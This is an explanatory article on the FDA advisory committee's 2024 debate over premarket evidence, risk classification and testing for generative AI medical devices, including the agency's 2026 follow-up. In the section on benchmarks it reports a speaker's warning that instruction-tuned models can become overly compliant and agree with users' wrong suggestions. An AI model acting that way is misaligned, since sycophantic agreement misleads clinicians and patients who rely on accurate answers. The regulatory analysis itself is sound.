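# The FDA Digital Health Advisory Committee's 2024 debate on premarket evidence for generative AI devices

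## What did the FDA ask the committee, and why?

The Digital Health Advisory Committee is a panel of outside experts that advises the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) on digital technology in medicine. It first met on 20 and 21 November 2024, in Gaithersburg, Maryland, to discuss medical devices built on generative AI, which produces new content such as text and images. The FDA regulates medical devices in the United States and had not yet authorised any of this kind. It asked the committee for advice on premarket evidence, meaning what a manufacturer submits to show that a device is safe and effective before selling it. It also asked how to manage the risks and how to check a device's performance once it is on sale.

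Ami Bhatt, chief innovation officer of the American College of Cardiology, chaired the meeting. Besides Bhatt and FDA staff, the agency's *Panel Roster* (2024) lists four voting members, eight temporary nonvoting members, an industry representative from the device maker Medtronic and a consumer representative from the University of Kentucky. Much of the panel's expertise in medical informatics came from the temporary members, including Peter Elkin of the University at Buffalo and Rita Kukafka of Columbia University.

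An advisory committee makes recommendations, which the FDA generally follows but is free to ignore, according to the agency's *Digital Health Advisory Committee Meeting Announcement* (2024). It cannot approve a device or write a rule. Some committees vote on whether a particular product is good enough to sell, but this one was not reviewing a product. The FDA's *Agenda* (2024) scheduled time for deliberation but not for a vote, and neither the agency's summary of the two days nor its minutes of the first day record one. Invited speakers from universities, hospitals and companies such as GE HealthCare and Google presented on each topic, members questioned them, and the committee then discussed the FDA's written questions. Members of the public could speak at a hearing each day.

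### What makes software a medical device

The Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act defines a device as an instrument, machine, implant or similar article intended, among other things, for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease, and software can qualify. Whether a product is a device therefore depends partly on its intended use, which the regulations define as the objective intent of the people legally responsible for its labelling. The FDA infers that intent from what they say about the product, how it is designed, and the circumstances in which they distribute it, so a disclaimer on the label isn't decisive by itself. But a firm's authorised device does not acquire a new intended use merely because the firm knows that doctors prescribe it for something else.

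Congress has excluded several kinds of software from the definition of a medical device. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) lists software for running a health care facility, encouraging a healthy lifestyle, keeping electronic patient records, and storing or displaying certain data. Some software that advises clinicians is also excluded if, among other conditions, the clinician can independently review the basis for the advice.

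The FDA's background paper for the meeting, *Executive Summary for the Digital Health Advisory Committee Meeting* (2024), applied this scheme to generative AI. A tool for training clinicians is probably not a device. A tool that generates health reminders for people with a chronic disease may be one, but the risk is low enough that the FDA may choose not to enforce the requirements, which it calls enforcement discretion. Software that analyses a particular patient's case and recommends a diagnosis or treatment is a device that the agency intends to regulate.

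How much a manufacturer must then show depends on risk. Class I devices carry the least, and most of them reach the market without premarket review. Class II devices carry moderate risk, and the FDA can attach special controls to them, such as a duty to monitor performance after sale. Class III is for the highest risk. Three routes lead through review:

- **510(k) notification** is for a device of low to moderate risk that resembles one already legally on the market, known as the predicate. The manufacturer has to show "substantial equivalence", which involves comparing the two devices' intended uses and technological characteristics.
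- **De Novo classification** is for a device of low to moderate risk that has no predicate.
- **Premarket approval** is for high-risk devices and requires clinical evidence.

Most AI devices so far have come through the 510(k) route, which compares a new device with an older one, but FDA staff doubted that generative devices could easily follow. They thought a generative device with exactly the same intended use as an older AI device would probably still differ in its technology, in ways that raise different questions of safety and effectiveness. A device that fails the comparison on those grounds needs De Novo classification or premarket approval, both of which are usually more demanding. At the meeting, Thomas Radman, a temporary member from the National Institutes of Health, asked whether comparing generative devices with older ones was valid at all. Keith Dreyer, an invited speaker from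 the hospital group Mass General Brigham, questioned whether equivalence tests were sufficient for generative AI and suggested validating devices case by case.

### Why the FDA expected trouble

Earlier medical AI mostly does one narrow job, such as outlining an organ on a scan or estimating a patient's risk of sepsis. Generative AI learns the patterns in a body of data and produces new content that resembles it. A large language model learns from huge quantities of text which words tend to follow which, then composes an answer piece by piece, usually choosing each piece partly at random. A foundation model is a large model of this general kind, trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks. The same model could underlie both a tool that finds tumour tissue in a biopsy image and a chatbot that discusses the pathology report. Generative models also hallucinate, meaning they produce false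 or invented content and present it as if it were correct. Because the same process produces the true and false parts, a reader may be unable to tell them apart by looking.

The FDA uses the term "GenAI-enabled device" for any product that meets the legal definition of a device and in which generative AI is integral to the output or function. Agency staff expected such devices to complicate review in several ways, starting with their inputs. A conventional AI device typically takes structured data, while a generative one may accept free text, images or both, and a slight change in the wording of a request can change the answer. It is impossible to test every input, so reviewers have to judge the device from a sample of a very large and poorly understood range.

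Outputs also vary, sometimes by design. The FDA's glossary defines a locked model as one that does not change with use and always gives the same output for the same input. A language model with frozen parameters does not meet that definition if it picks its words partly at random. In 2024 the FDA had not yet authorised any AI device with an unlocked model. This variation also makes a product's purpose less clear. FDA staff gave the example of software meant to summarise a conversation between a doctor and a patient. The software may hallucinate a diagnosis that neither of them mentioned, and so perform a diagnostic function it was not meant to have.

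The manufacturer often does not control the foundation model in its device. The model usually comes from another company, which may not disclose the training data or architecture and may change the model later. The FDA's policy on off-the-shelf software in medical devices already held that a manufacturer using such software gives up control over the software's life cycle but remains responsible for the device. FDA staff saw a similar problem with foundation models, made harder because a change to the model could alter the device's behaviour or even its intended use.

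FDA staff wrote that many of these evidence needs apply to AI devices generally, and that existing methods for testing diagnostic software might still work for generative devices with some additional evidence. Quality control on inputs and outputs, careful prompt design, or limiting a model to one medical topic can make a product testable with ordinary quantitative methods. Open-ended products are hard to test, particularly those that cover many fields of medicine or deal directly with patients without a clinician watching.

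### The questions

The FDA (2024) put three questions to the committee. The one on premarket evaluation took for granted that foundation models "will change over time" and that information about their training data may be limited. So the committee was not debating whether manufacturers should be allowed to use such models. It had to say what the agency should see given that they do. The question had four parts:

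- **Device description.** What should a manufacturer say about the device in its submission? The FDA's examples were whether there is a human in the loop, meaning a person who reviews the output before it affects care, and whether the device only recalls existing information or generates new recommendations.
- **Performance evidence.** What evidence about performance and training data, specific to generative AI, should the agency consider in deciding whether a device is safe and effective?
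- **Usability and transparency.** What new risks arise when people use these devices, and what do clinicians, patients and caregivers need to know in order to control them?
- **Metrics.** Which measures of performance are most informative, especially for systems that combine text and images?

For the last part, the agency gave examples of two kinds of measures. Some come from machine learning research, such as perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts a text, and the Fréchet inception distance, which measures how closely a set of generated images resembles real ones. Others measure the frequency and type of a device's errors. The distinction matters in medicine because a report can read like a radiologist's and still place a fracture in the wrong arm.

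The second question, on risk management, covered the new uses that generative AI makes possible and the controls those uses call for on governance, training, feedback and real-world evaluation. The third concerned postmarket monitoring, which checks how a device performs after it goes on sale. The agency asked how to track accuracy as a device adapts to new data, how to keep it consistent across hospitals with different patients, and how to monitor a device that sends queries to consumer AI services that are not themselves medical devices. The three topics overlap because the less a reviewer can establish before sale, the more depends on monitoring afterwards.

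The FDA asked the committee what kinds of information to collect. It did not ask for any thresholds, such as what rate of hallucination would be tolerable or how much better than existing care a device ought to be. Fifteen people from different fields can agree more easily on what to collect than on a threshold.

### How far the records can be trusted

Agency staff wrote the executive summary before the meeting, and its disclaimer states that it is neither draft nor final guidance and proposes no policy change. The summary is good evidence of what worried the FDA, but it does not cover the committee's views. The main source for those is the FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2024), which covers both days in six pages.

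The FDA's summary often uses the agency's own phrase "The Committee generally agreed". It doesn't say how many members agreed or name them, so the phrase could describe a unanimous committee or a majority with two or three members unpersuaded. The verbs are somewhat informative. The FDA writes that the committee "agreed" that premarket evaluation should include a proposal for postmarket monitoring, but only "stated" that it could include comparison with other models. The agency doesn't define these terms, though, so they shouldn't be read as a formal scale.

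The FDA's *Summary Minutes for Day 1* (2024) are only partly independent of the 24-hour summary. They name the speakers and describe individual members' questions, and they are the source for Radman's exchange with Dreyer. But their account of the committee's answers to the FDA's questions repeats the 24-hour summary word for word. Bhatt approved the minutes in February 2025, which is some assurance that the chair found them fair. The FDA has also posted transcripts of both days, where readers can check for any dissent that the summary omitted or played down.

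### Where things stand in late 2026

In September 2026, nearly two years after the meeting, Grace Davis Jamison, a spokesperson for the Department of Health and Human Services, told the trade publication MedTech Dive that the FDA had authorised more than 1,500 devices with an AI component but still no generative AI devices. That June, the Congressional Research Service had put the total at about 1,450 and also found no sign of a generative device among them.

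This is hard to reconcile with an announcement by UpDoc, which makes AI agents for clinical tasks. On 25 June 2026, the company said that the FDA had cleared what it calls the first medical software to use patient-facing large language models, according to the law firm McGuireWoods' *A Pathway for Clinical AI Developers Opens* (2026). Both statements can be true if the FDA does not regard the language model as integral to UpDoc's device, for instance because the model handles the conversation while other software makes the decisions. A comment quoted in IntuitionLabs' *FDA Clears First LLM Medical Device* supports this explanation, describing the clearance as a "cage built around" the model and not an authorisation of the model itself. That is secondhand evidence from a vendor's website, so the explanation is plausible but far from certain. If it is right, the count of zero depends heavily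 on what the FDA considers "integral".

The lack of authorised generative devices is also weak evidence that the FDA has been turning them away. Suzanne Levy Friedman, a lawyer at the firm Honigman, told MedTech Dive that most generative tools on the market are "dancing around the FDA-regulated space" and that companies are sticking to administrative work until the agency clarifies its requirements. Other companies are moving towards review. The FDA has given a handful of generative products breakthrough designation, which speeds up development and review but does not permit sale. Two of these products draft radiology reports from chest X-rays. The agency has also admitted generative devices to a pilot programme called TEMPO, in which companies collect real-world data while exempt from premarket authorisation. One participant, Limbic, delivers cognitive behavioural therapy through phone calls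 with an AI voice agent.

The FDA returned to the committee's subject on 18 August 2026, when it issued a discussion paper and asked for public comments by 19 October under docket FDA-2026-N-7874. The paper tentatively suggests a two-axis grid for assessing risk, confidential files in which foundation model developers could describe their models to the agency, and competence tests loosely modelled on how physicians qualify. In *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*, Reuter (2026) reported in early November that the agency had received hundreds of comments. On its web page for the paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, the FDA says the document is neither draft nor final guidance and leaves open whether the agency would need new legal powers to do what the paper discusses.

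## How can the FDA define a device's purpose when it is built on someone else's general-purpose model?

FDA staff illustrated the problem with two imaginary products. One is the visit summariser described above, which may add a diagnosis that nobody made. The other is a phone app for people who want to take a herbal remedy alongside a drug. The user enters both names, and the app reports whether the literature mentions an interaction and, if so, what type. The FDA thinks a conventional version of this app may be a device, but one with so little risk that the agency doesn't intend to enforce the device requirements.

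Staff then imagined the same app, with the same stated purpose, running on a poorly controlled generative model. The app might find an interaction and direct the patient to a different combination of herb and drug. That amounts to recommending treatment, which staff treated as a new device function. The app might also get the interaction wrong. Staff thought an app that only gave false information might still fall outside the definition of a device, but they wanted developers to consider whether generative AI was the right tool for looking up known facts.

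This is an odd place to draw the line. An app that wrongly tells a patient a dangerous combination is safe could do as much harm as one that suggests an untested combination, but only the suggestion clearly changes the app's purpose.

### How stray output affects the review

The FDA infers a product's intended use partly from its design, so if a summariser's design lets it produce diagnoses, that is some evidence that the product is diagnostic. FDA staff wrote that without adequate controls on a product's output, it is hard to determine the limits of its intended use, and therefore whether it is a device.

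If a device's purpose is unclear, so is its risk. A tool that restates what a doctor said carries little risk and may not be a device, while one that analyses a patient's case and offers a diagnosis is clearly a device the agency regulates. If software usually restates but occasionally diagnoses, a reviewer has no obvious way to classify it or decide which controls to require.

The class in turn affects the review route. The 510(k) comparison is particularly difficult because new technology must not raise different questions of safety and effectiveness from those raised by the predicate. If the predicate builds its summary by copying sentences from the transcript, it can leave out something important but cannot add a diagnosis. A generative summariser can add one, so the reviewer has to ask how often it invents content and whether the doctor would catch it, which were not concerns with the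 predicate. A summariser whose output strays into diagnosis may fail even earlier in the comparison, because its intended use no longer matches the predicate's.

A device that fails the comparison can still reach the market. According to the FDA's *Summary Minutes for Day 2* (2024), Jessica Paulsen, the agency's associate director for digital health in its device evaluation office, said the FDA may create new device types for generative AI through De Novo classification, with controls and monitoring requirements tailored to them. A device classified this way can serve as the predicate for later ones, so the 510(k) problem may be worst for the first product of each kind.

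Two outside speakers wanted the FDA to go further. Christopher Longhurst of UC San Diego, an invited speaker, asked it to consider whether the 510(k) route was adequate for AI algorithms and whether the agency needed more authority to require outcome data. Robert Steinbrook of the advocacy group Public Citizen argued at the public hearing that some generative devices should be presumed Class III or should go through new, more rigorous review routes.

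Some evidence suggests that generated output is a bigger obstacle than the underlying foundation model. *Foundation Models in AI SaMD*, a survey of software as a medical device by the consultancy Innolitics, lists two 510(k) clearances in early 2026 for CT triage products from Aidoc. The public summary of each describes a "foundation model-based" AI system. Triage software flags scans that may need urgent attention, and reviewers can compare its flags with those of an older product much more easily than they can compare free text. Two products from one company are weak evidence, though, especially about models that an outside supplier can change.

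Narrowing a model's output is therefore attractive. According to the FDA's minutes of the first day, Pratik Shah, a temporary member from the University of California, Irvine, suggested limiting the scope of models not fully trained on clinical data. Radman asked whether generative AI should have unbounded outputs or a narrower focus. Noah Zimmerman, a speaker at the public hearing, replied that either was feasible, depending on the intended use.

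But a narrow purpose is easier to state than to enforce. Michael Schlosser of the hospital company HCA Healthcare described a generative tool that helps nurses hand over patients between shifts. When Diana Miller, the industry representative, asked him to clarify its intended use, he said it was for handover and was not a medical device. He may well be right, but the tool does a similar job to the FDA's visit summariser. HCA also evidently took the risk of false content seriously, since it asked users to rate the tool's factuality.

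### What the committee wanted in a device description

The committee's main answer was to ask manufacturers to describe their devices more fully. According to the FDA's summary, the committee generally agreed that a submission should state the intended use, with detailed use cases and the care setting. Manufacturers should also say whether they intend a human to be in the loop, how that person will interact with the AI, and what expertise and training the user needs. The committee also wanted the size and type of the datasets used for development and testing, and the demographics of the patients in them.

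For the underlying foundation models, the committee recommended describing any limits on inputs and outputs, the device's known or potential failure modes, and whether the models are locked. It also asked for details of cybersecurity and privacy. A model card, a short standard document on a model's training, testing and weaknesses, could include some of this information.

Limits on a device's output probably do the most to establish its intended use, because a reviewer can test them. For example, a reviewer can try to defeat a built-in filter that removes any diagnosis absent from the transcript, rather than relying on the manufacturer's claim that the product only summarises visits. The user's expertise also matters because it affects whether errors the filter misses are caught. A doctor who was in the room can recognise an invented diagnosis, but a patient reading the summary at home may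 not.

In their background paper, FDA staff had listed more technical details that a submission might include, such as the prompts built into the product, the prompting users can do, and temperature and similar settings, which control how randomly a model picks its words. Staff also wanted to know how the manufacturer had fine-tuned the model (trained it further for a particular task), because the fine-tuning might govern the intended use. A manufacturer can usually report these things even if it knows little about the original model.

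### The dispute over off-label use

Even a good description can't stop people from using a device for something else. Doctors may use an authorised device off-label, meaning for a purpose the FDA has not reviewed, and a general-purpose model gives them many more opportunities to do so. Craven (2024), in *Generative AI*, reported that Elkin pointed out that the models' abilities go well beyond what anyone tests. He thought the committee should at some point discuss whether to ban off-label use of these models or monitor it closely.

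Thomas Maddox, a cardiologist at Washington University in St. Louis and a voting member, objected. He said the FDA establishes that a drug or device is safe and effective for a particular use and then leaves clinicians to use it as they see fit. He called dictating use "a fool's errand" because the uses will be so varied, and he also thought it inappropriate under the agency's statutes.

Radman counted off-label use among the new risks of generative AI. He suggested that if the risks are higher than those of earlier products, the panel should perhaps decide whether a generative device has to be more accurate than the older product. Requiring greater accuracy would be a significant departure from the 510(k) route, which requires only equivalence. The FDA's summary of the committee's advice contains no answer to his question and does not mention off-label use.

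Maddox had the stronger legal argument. The FDA does not regulate the practice of medicine, and a device's intended use doesn't change just because the firm knows of off-label use. But his comparison with drugs assumes that a clinician decides to depart from the label. In the FDA's own examples, a doctor asks for a summary and gets a diagnosis without having made any such decision. This is better understood as the device failing to stay within its purpose, and the manufacturer is responsible for that failure. Banning off-label use would not prevent such failures, and Maddox's objection is not a reason to tolerate them.

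Monitoring would help with both problems, and it attracted more support. Craven reported that committee members wanted postmarket surveillance to reduce the risks of off-label use. The FDA summarized this more generally, as advice to monitor how people are using the product.

### Responsibility without control

A manufacturer that builds its device on a third-party foundation model may not know enough to describe its own product. The FDA therefore compared these models with off-the-shelf software, where the manufacturer gives up control but keeps responsibility. Buying general-purpose software lets a manufacturer concentrate on the functions specific to its device, but staff also noted that such software isn't appropriate for every medical use.

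The comparison with off-the-shelf software is right about who is responsible, but it probably understates the difficulty. An operating system, a typical off-the-shelf component, runs the program that does the medical work, whereas a foundation model may do that work itself. If the supplier changes the model, the device's advice can change even though the manufacturer has altered nothing.

The FDA noted that a supplier may not reveal a model's architecture, its training data or how it was trained. Without the data, it is hard to identify biases that the device has inherited, and a later change in the mix of data could introduce new ones. Staff also thought a manufacturer that knows little about the base model might find it difficult to write an accurate device description.

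The manufacturer may also not control whether a model is locked, because the model's developer chooses how to deploy it. The FDA's terms don't fit these models well. A frozen language model that samples its answers meets only half of the glossary's definition of "locked", because it does not change with use but can give different outputs for the same input. It isn't clearly unlocked either. FDA staff treated "unlocked" as interchangeable with "continual machine learning", which involves a defined process for learning from new data, and a frozen model has no such process.

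The FDA said in 2024 that it had yet to authorise any unlocked device, meaning one that keeps learning. Manufacturers can't infer from this how the agency would treat a frozen model whose answers vary, or a model that learns nothing from use but that its supplier replaces every few months. Paulsen distinguished generative devices from adaptive ones on the second day, when she said that none of the 950 AI devices authorised by then was generative or adaptive.

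According to the FDA's summary, the committee said it may be important to provide information on the data used to train or tune a third-party model, "to the extent possible". Where manufacturers cannot establish what is in the model, the committee wanted them to find ways to mitigate the resulting uncertainty, and it did not propose excluding such models. It also called for new tools to characterise foundation models and their effect on a device. It agreed that every submission should include a postmarket monitoring plan, which could matter most when little is known about the model. Dreyer, the invited speaker from Mass General Brigham, suggested monitoring the device's immediate performance and separately validating any change in the foundation model.

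Apurv Soni, a temporary member from UMass Chan Medical School, supported "nutrition labels" for models, Craven reported. But when a device is built on a repurposed foundation model, he wanted the agency to separate what is needed for safety from "the onerous task that's unachievable". He pointed out that clinicians were already starting to use many of these tools. If the agency demands something no manufacturer can provide, clinicians might keep using general-purpose products that nobody has reviewed.

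The words "to the extent possible" accommodate Soni's concern. But some manufacturers will ask their supplier for the training data and be refused, others will never ask, and under this wording their submissions could look much the same. The FDA also has limited means of pressing the supplier. According to the FDA's minutes of the second day, agency official Sonja Fulmer told the committee in a discussion of shared responsibility that device manufacturers are the ones within the agency's purview.

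### What the FDA suggested in 2026

The August 2026 discussion paper contains a tentative response to each of these problems. It is a set of questions, and *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) counts 26 of them.

For judging risk, the FDA suggests placing each function of a device on a grid with two axes. One axis is how severe the harm could be if somebody relied on a wrong output. The other is what the function does and how independently it does it. Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* describes four positions along this activity axis:

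- **Informational, non-directive:** for example, a risk score for a future cardiovascular event.
- **Informational, action-directing:** for example, a strongly worded recommendation to seek emergency care.
- **Action-taking, supervised** by a health care professional.
- **Action-taking, fully autonomous.**

Risk depends on both axes, so a function that takes action isn't automatically the riskiest. The grid handles the herb and drug app better than intended use alone does. When the app starts recommending other combinations, it moves along the activity axis. The grid also accounts for false reassurance about a dangerous combination, because the other axis measures how severe the consequences of relying on an error would be.

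The FDA treats directiveness as a matter of degree. An output may become more directive as it becomes more specific or personal, even if it avoids words such as "should", according to Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026). Adding "talk to your doctor" may not make it less directive. This makes it harder for a manufacturer to avoid a risk category through careful wording, much as a disclaimer on the label doesn't settle intended use.

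The agency is also considering whether the same output is riskier for a patient than for a professional, or for a generalist than for a specialist. A function that only displays a measurement can be risky if the user cannot check it. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) connects this concern with the existing exclusion for some software whose advice a clinician can check independently, though the firm adds that the two schemes do not match exactly.

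A chatbot has no single position on the grid because it may begin with general information and become more directive with each exchange. The FDA asks how to treat such systems. A cautious regulator could place the device according to the most directive output it is reasonably likely to produce, which would give manufacturers a strong reason to build in firm limits.

Lawyers have found larger gaps. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) objects that the grid does not help a developer determine whether a function is a device. The firm also finds it unclear how the grid relates to Classes I to III, or how much evidence the FDA would expect for each region of the grid. These omissions are serious here because the app that gives false information about interactions might score as risky on the grid and still fall outside the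 definition of a device. The law firm WSGR is more positive. Although the FDA did not design the grid to settle classification, the firm thinks it probably offers insight into how the agency thinks about classes and enforcement discretion.

When a device uses a third-party model, the FDA's approach is to evaluate the finished device as users will encounter it. WSGR explains that a good result for the foundation model alone is unlikely to be enough, because the manufacturer's prompts, guardrails, data retrieval and user interface all affect performance. This partly answers Soni, since a manufacturer can test what its device does without knowing everything about how the supplier trained the model. But those results can become out of date when the supplier updates the model.

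The FDA therefore asks how manufacturers should detect and respond to such updates. Covington suggests they could use contractual arrangements and technical controls. Depending on the change, the FDA could require anything from internal documentation to authorisation before the change takes effect, according to Arnold & Porter. A predetermined change control plan, in which the FDA approves specified future changes in advance, might cover some updates. But the manufacturer has to describe those changes beforehand, which Hall Render notes is difficult for generative systems, and it is even harder when another company decides what to change.

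The FDA suggests foundation model device master files to deal with missing information. A model's developer would voluntarily send confidential information directly to the agency, and a device manufacturer could refer to the file in its submission with the developer's permission. Hall Render lists possible contents, including the model's architecture, the origin of its training data, known failure modes, results for different patient groups and commitments about updates. One file could serve many devices, which would save repeated work. A file would not authorise the model for any medical use, and each manufacturer would still have to show that its own device was safe and effective.

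Master files would let a developer inform the FDA about its model without revealing its secrets to customers or competitors. But developers would have to choose to take part, and a company that sells a general-purpose model to many industries may see little benefit in preparing a file for the FDA. Master files also help the reviewer more than the device manufacturer, because the developer may share the file only with the agency. The FDA could then know about a weakness in the model that the manufacturer does not, even though the manufacturer is legally responsible for the device and would be expected to design around the weakness.

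## What tests would show that a device with variable outputs is safe and effective?

A manufacturer that knows little about its foundation model can still test the finished device. The committee gave the FDA a long list of things to measure, but much less advice on how many cases to test, how many times to repeat each one, or what result would be good enough.

According to the FDA's 24-hour summary, the committee generally agreed that the right measures depend on the intended use. The usual measures for a diagnostic device are sensitivity, the share of people with a condition whom it correctly identifies, and specificity, the share of people without the condition whom it correctly clears. These suit a generative device that gives a yes-or-no answer, such as whether a scan shows a bleed, but are less suited to one that writes visit summaries. A summary might contain forty correct statements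 and still omit something the next doctor needs to know.

The committee therefore recommended other measures, including repeatability and reproducibility. Repeatability usually means how closely a device's answers agree when someone runs the same input again under the same conditions. Reproducibility is whether they still agree when the conditions change, for example at another hospital. The committee also wanted uncertainty estimates, which could mean the margin of error around a test result or the device's stated confidence in an answer. Stated confidence is useful only if it matches how often the device is right, so about nine in ten answers given with 90% confidence should be correct.

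The list also included hallucination rates, error rates and the severity of errors. The two rates differ because some errors, such as leaving an allergy out of a summary, don't involve inventing anything. A device with more errors can be safer if those errors are less severe. For example, a summariser that misspells the clinic's name in 20 of 1,000 summaries is safer than one that invents a drug allergy in 2 of 1,000, despite having ten times the error rate. The FDA's summary gives no formula for weighting errors by severity. A single weighted score could hide serious errors among trivial ones, so reporting serious errors separately is probably better.

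Stress tests use deliberately difficult inputs, such as a transcript in which the doctor mentions two contradictory doses. Edge cases are unusual but legitimate, such as a patient with a very rare disease. The committee also asked for results in different populations and settings, because an average can hide a serious failure. For example, a device could be right 95% of the time overall but wrong half the time for a group that makes up a tenth of the test cases.

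Craven reported that members also wanted to know how a generative model compares with existing models that don't use generative AI, and how different temperature settings affect its responses.

### How sampling settings change the output

Temperature changes the probabilities a language model gives to possible next words. In effect, the software raises each probability to the power of one divided by the temperature, then rescales the results to add up to one. A low temperature therefore favours the most likely words.

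Suppose a patient has a fracture in the left arm, and a model drafting the report gives "left" a probability of 90% and "right" 10%. At a temperature of 1, the report names the wrong arm 10% of the time. That falls to about 1% at a temperature of 0.5 and rises to 25% at 2. FDA staff also named two related settings. Top-K limits the choice to a fixed number of the most likely words, and top-p limits it to the smallest group of words whose probabilities together reach a chosen total.

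Lowering the temperature makes a device more repeatable but not necessarily more accurate. If the model assigns a higher probability to "right" than to "left" when the fracture is in the left arm, a temperature near zero would put the fracture in the wrong arm every time. A tester would at least find that error on the first run. But a low temperature doesn't make the device insensitive to wording, so a test has to vary the phrasing of a request as well as repeat it. The tester should also use the settings the device will be sold with, since results at one temperature may not hold at another.

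### An illustration: what 300 clean cases prove

In a hypothetical test, a manufacturer runs a visit summariser once on each of 300 transcripts and finds no serious fabrications. If the true rate of serious fabrication were 1%, the chance of finding none in 300 summaries would be 0.99 to the power of 300, or about 5%. So the test cannot rule out rates up to about 1% at the usual 95% confidence level.

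If a test of *n* cases finds no serious fabrications, the upper 95% confidence limit on the true rate is about 3/*n*. (The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.) A device with a perfect record on about 300 cases could therefore still produce up to about 500 serious fabrications a year at a hospital group that generates 50,000 summaries a year. Lowering the limit to one in 1,000 would take about 3,000 cases without a serious fabrication. These estimates assume that the test transcripts resemble those in ordinary practice and that the graders notice every fabrication.

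Variable output also makes errors easier to miss in testing. If a device invents a diagnosis in one out of ten runs on a particular transcript, a single test of that transcript has a 90% chance of missing the error. Five runs have only a 41% chance of exposing it (1 − 0.9⁵), and it takes 29 runs to reach a 95% chance.

Repeating runs is no substitute for testing more patients. Running 300 transcripts five times each produces 1,500 summaries, but the test still covers only 300 visits, so the 3/*n* rule should use 300. A single pass through many cases, however, can show that a device is unstable without showing which cases are affected. If 20 of the 300 transcripts each have a one-in-ten chance of producing an error, one pass will find two errors on average and has a 12% chance of finding none. A submission should therefore report the number of cases and the number of runs per case separately.

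The FDA's summary contains no advice from the committee on either number, though Radman raised sample sizes for trials. In reply, Pranav Rajpurkar, an invited speaker who develops AI that writes radiology reports, outlined a trial that would compare AI-generated drafts with standard care, looking at error rates and their clinical significance.

### Who or what grades the answers

The illustration assumes that somebody can recognise a serious fabrication, but doing so is a large part of the work of evaluating free text. Aldo Badano, who directs the FDA's division for imaging, diagnostics and software reliability, described three methods of evaluation, according to the agency's minutes of the first day.

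Benchmarking, which tests a model on a standard set of cases, allows large-scale comparisons. Its weakness is overfitting, where a model does well on one dataset and worse on others. This risk is harder to assess when nobody outside the supplier knows whether the test cases were in the foundation model's training data.

Expert evaluation is adaptable and clinically relevant, but it is subjective and takes a lot of work. At five minutes per summary, one clinician would need 250 hours to grade the 3,000 cases in the illustration, and a second opinion on each case would double that.

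The third method grades outputs with an automated tool, such as another model. Badano's team was working on this for the written conclusions of radiology reports, with a focus on factual accuracy. He warned that it needs careful oversight to avoid "inter-model leakage". The term isn't explained in the minutes, but it probably means that the grader and the device may share data or tendencies, so the grader could accept the device's mistakes as correct. A sensible compromise would be for clinicians to grade a sample and check the automated grader against it before using the tool for the rest.

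Rajpurkar said that the older automated scores, BLEU and BERTScore, are poor measures of medical text because they fail to capture medical context. BLEU, originally a measure for machine translation, counts how many short sequences of words a generated text shares with a reference text. BERTScore compares the meanings of the words in the two texts, as a language model represents them. The phrases "no evidence of a fracture in the left arm" and "evidence of a fracture in the left arm" differ by one word but have opposite meanings, while "the bones of the left arm are intact" correctly paraphrases the first but shares few of its phrases.

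His team's alternatives assess medical accuracy, anatomy and negation. RadCliQ combines several measures into one score designed to agree better with experts' ratings. FineRadScore identifies the specific errors in a report and grades them by clinical significance, which is closer to what the committee asked for. A reviewer can use an overall score to rank two devices, but needs to know what the errors are to decide whether they are tolerable. Both measures are for radiology reports, and it isn't obvious how to adapt them to a chatbot whose questions affect what the patient says next.

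### Benchmarks against clinical validation

Several invited speakers thought these tests would miss too much if no clinician or patient used the device. Danielle Bitterman said current benchmarks do not reflect real clinical applications. She also warned that training a model to follow instructions and preferences can make it overly compliant. A benchmark of neutrally worded questions would be unlikely to detect this, because the problem appears when a user suggests something wrong and the model goes along with it.

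Gabriella Waters made the more basic objection that benchmarking measures capability and performance but not risk. Risk also depends on what people do with a wrong answer, which a set of test questions doesn't measure. Rajpurkar noted that medical exams differ from real conversations with patients. An exam question supplies the relevant facts, while a patient may not know which facts are relevant.

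Rajpurkar reported from his own research that AI-generated reports saved radiologists time and increased their confidence, but that experts often preferred reports written by other experts, especially for abnormal cases. If most scans in a test set are normal, a drafting tool could score well on average while doing worst on the patients who most need an accurate report. Radiologists' added confidence could be good or bad, depending on whether they also became more accurate. The FDA's minutes give no figures for these comparisons, so the size of the differences can't be judged from them.

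These speakers disagreed about what to add to benchmarks, but none argued for abandoning them. Dreyer wanted standalone performance testing, continued monitoring, and pragmatic clinical evaluation, which generally means testing in ordinary care with ordinary users. Schlosser wanted to evaluate the entire system, including the people using it. The committee also discussed standalone testing and monitoring, along with clinical validation specific to each site.

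Site-specific validation is the most demanding of these, but it makes sense because hospitals differ in their patients, their records and how their staff work. A small hospital is in a worse position than the manufacturer in the illustration, since it may not have 300 suitable cases, let alone 3,000. Local testing is therefore much better at finding large failures, such as a device that misreads the hospital's record format, than at finding rare fabrications. Hospitals would have to pool their results to find those. At the public hearing, Bernardo Bizzo described one attempt to do this, the American College of Radiology's Assess-AI programme, which compares an AI tool's performance at individual sites with national benchmarks and was then collecting data from 15 pilot sites.

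Members also differed on what a clinical study should measure. Kukafka stressed outcome measures, such as clinician or patient preference. Shah suggested that preference testing could replace traditional metrics for models not fully trained on clinical data. Preference is easy to measure but a weak test of safety, because a reader may prefer a fluent report that contains an invented finding. Bizzo proposed tracking clinically meaningful changes between the AI's draft and the radiologist's final report. This measure is more informative, but it cannot detect errors that the radiologist also misses.

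The FDA has since accepted much of the criticism of benchmarks. In a request for comments on monitoring AI devices, the agency said that manufacturers mostly evaluate them with retrospective tests or static benchmarks, which were not designed to predict behaviour in changing, real-world settings (Medical Device Network, *FDA seeks industry feedback on AI medical device safety monitoring*). This is a good reason not to authorise a risky device on a benchmark score alone. Benchmarks are still useful, because they can help rule out bad devices cheaply and manufacturers can run them again whenever the underlying model changes.

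Public Citizen wanted a much heavier burden of proof. In *Testimony before the FDA's Center for Devices and Radiological Health*, Steinbrook (2024) argued that the risks of generative devices are not fully known and that companies may cut corners in the rush to sell them. He wanted a Class III presumption or stricter review routes, along with compulsory monitoring, notices to users when a device underperforms, and procedures for removing unsafe devices promptly.

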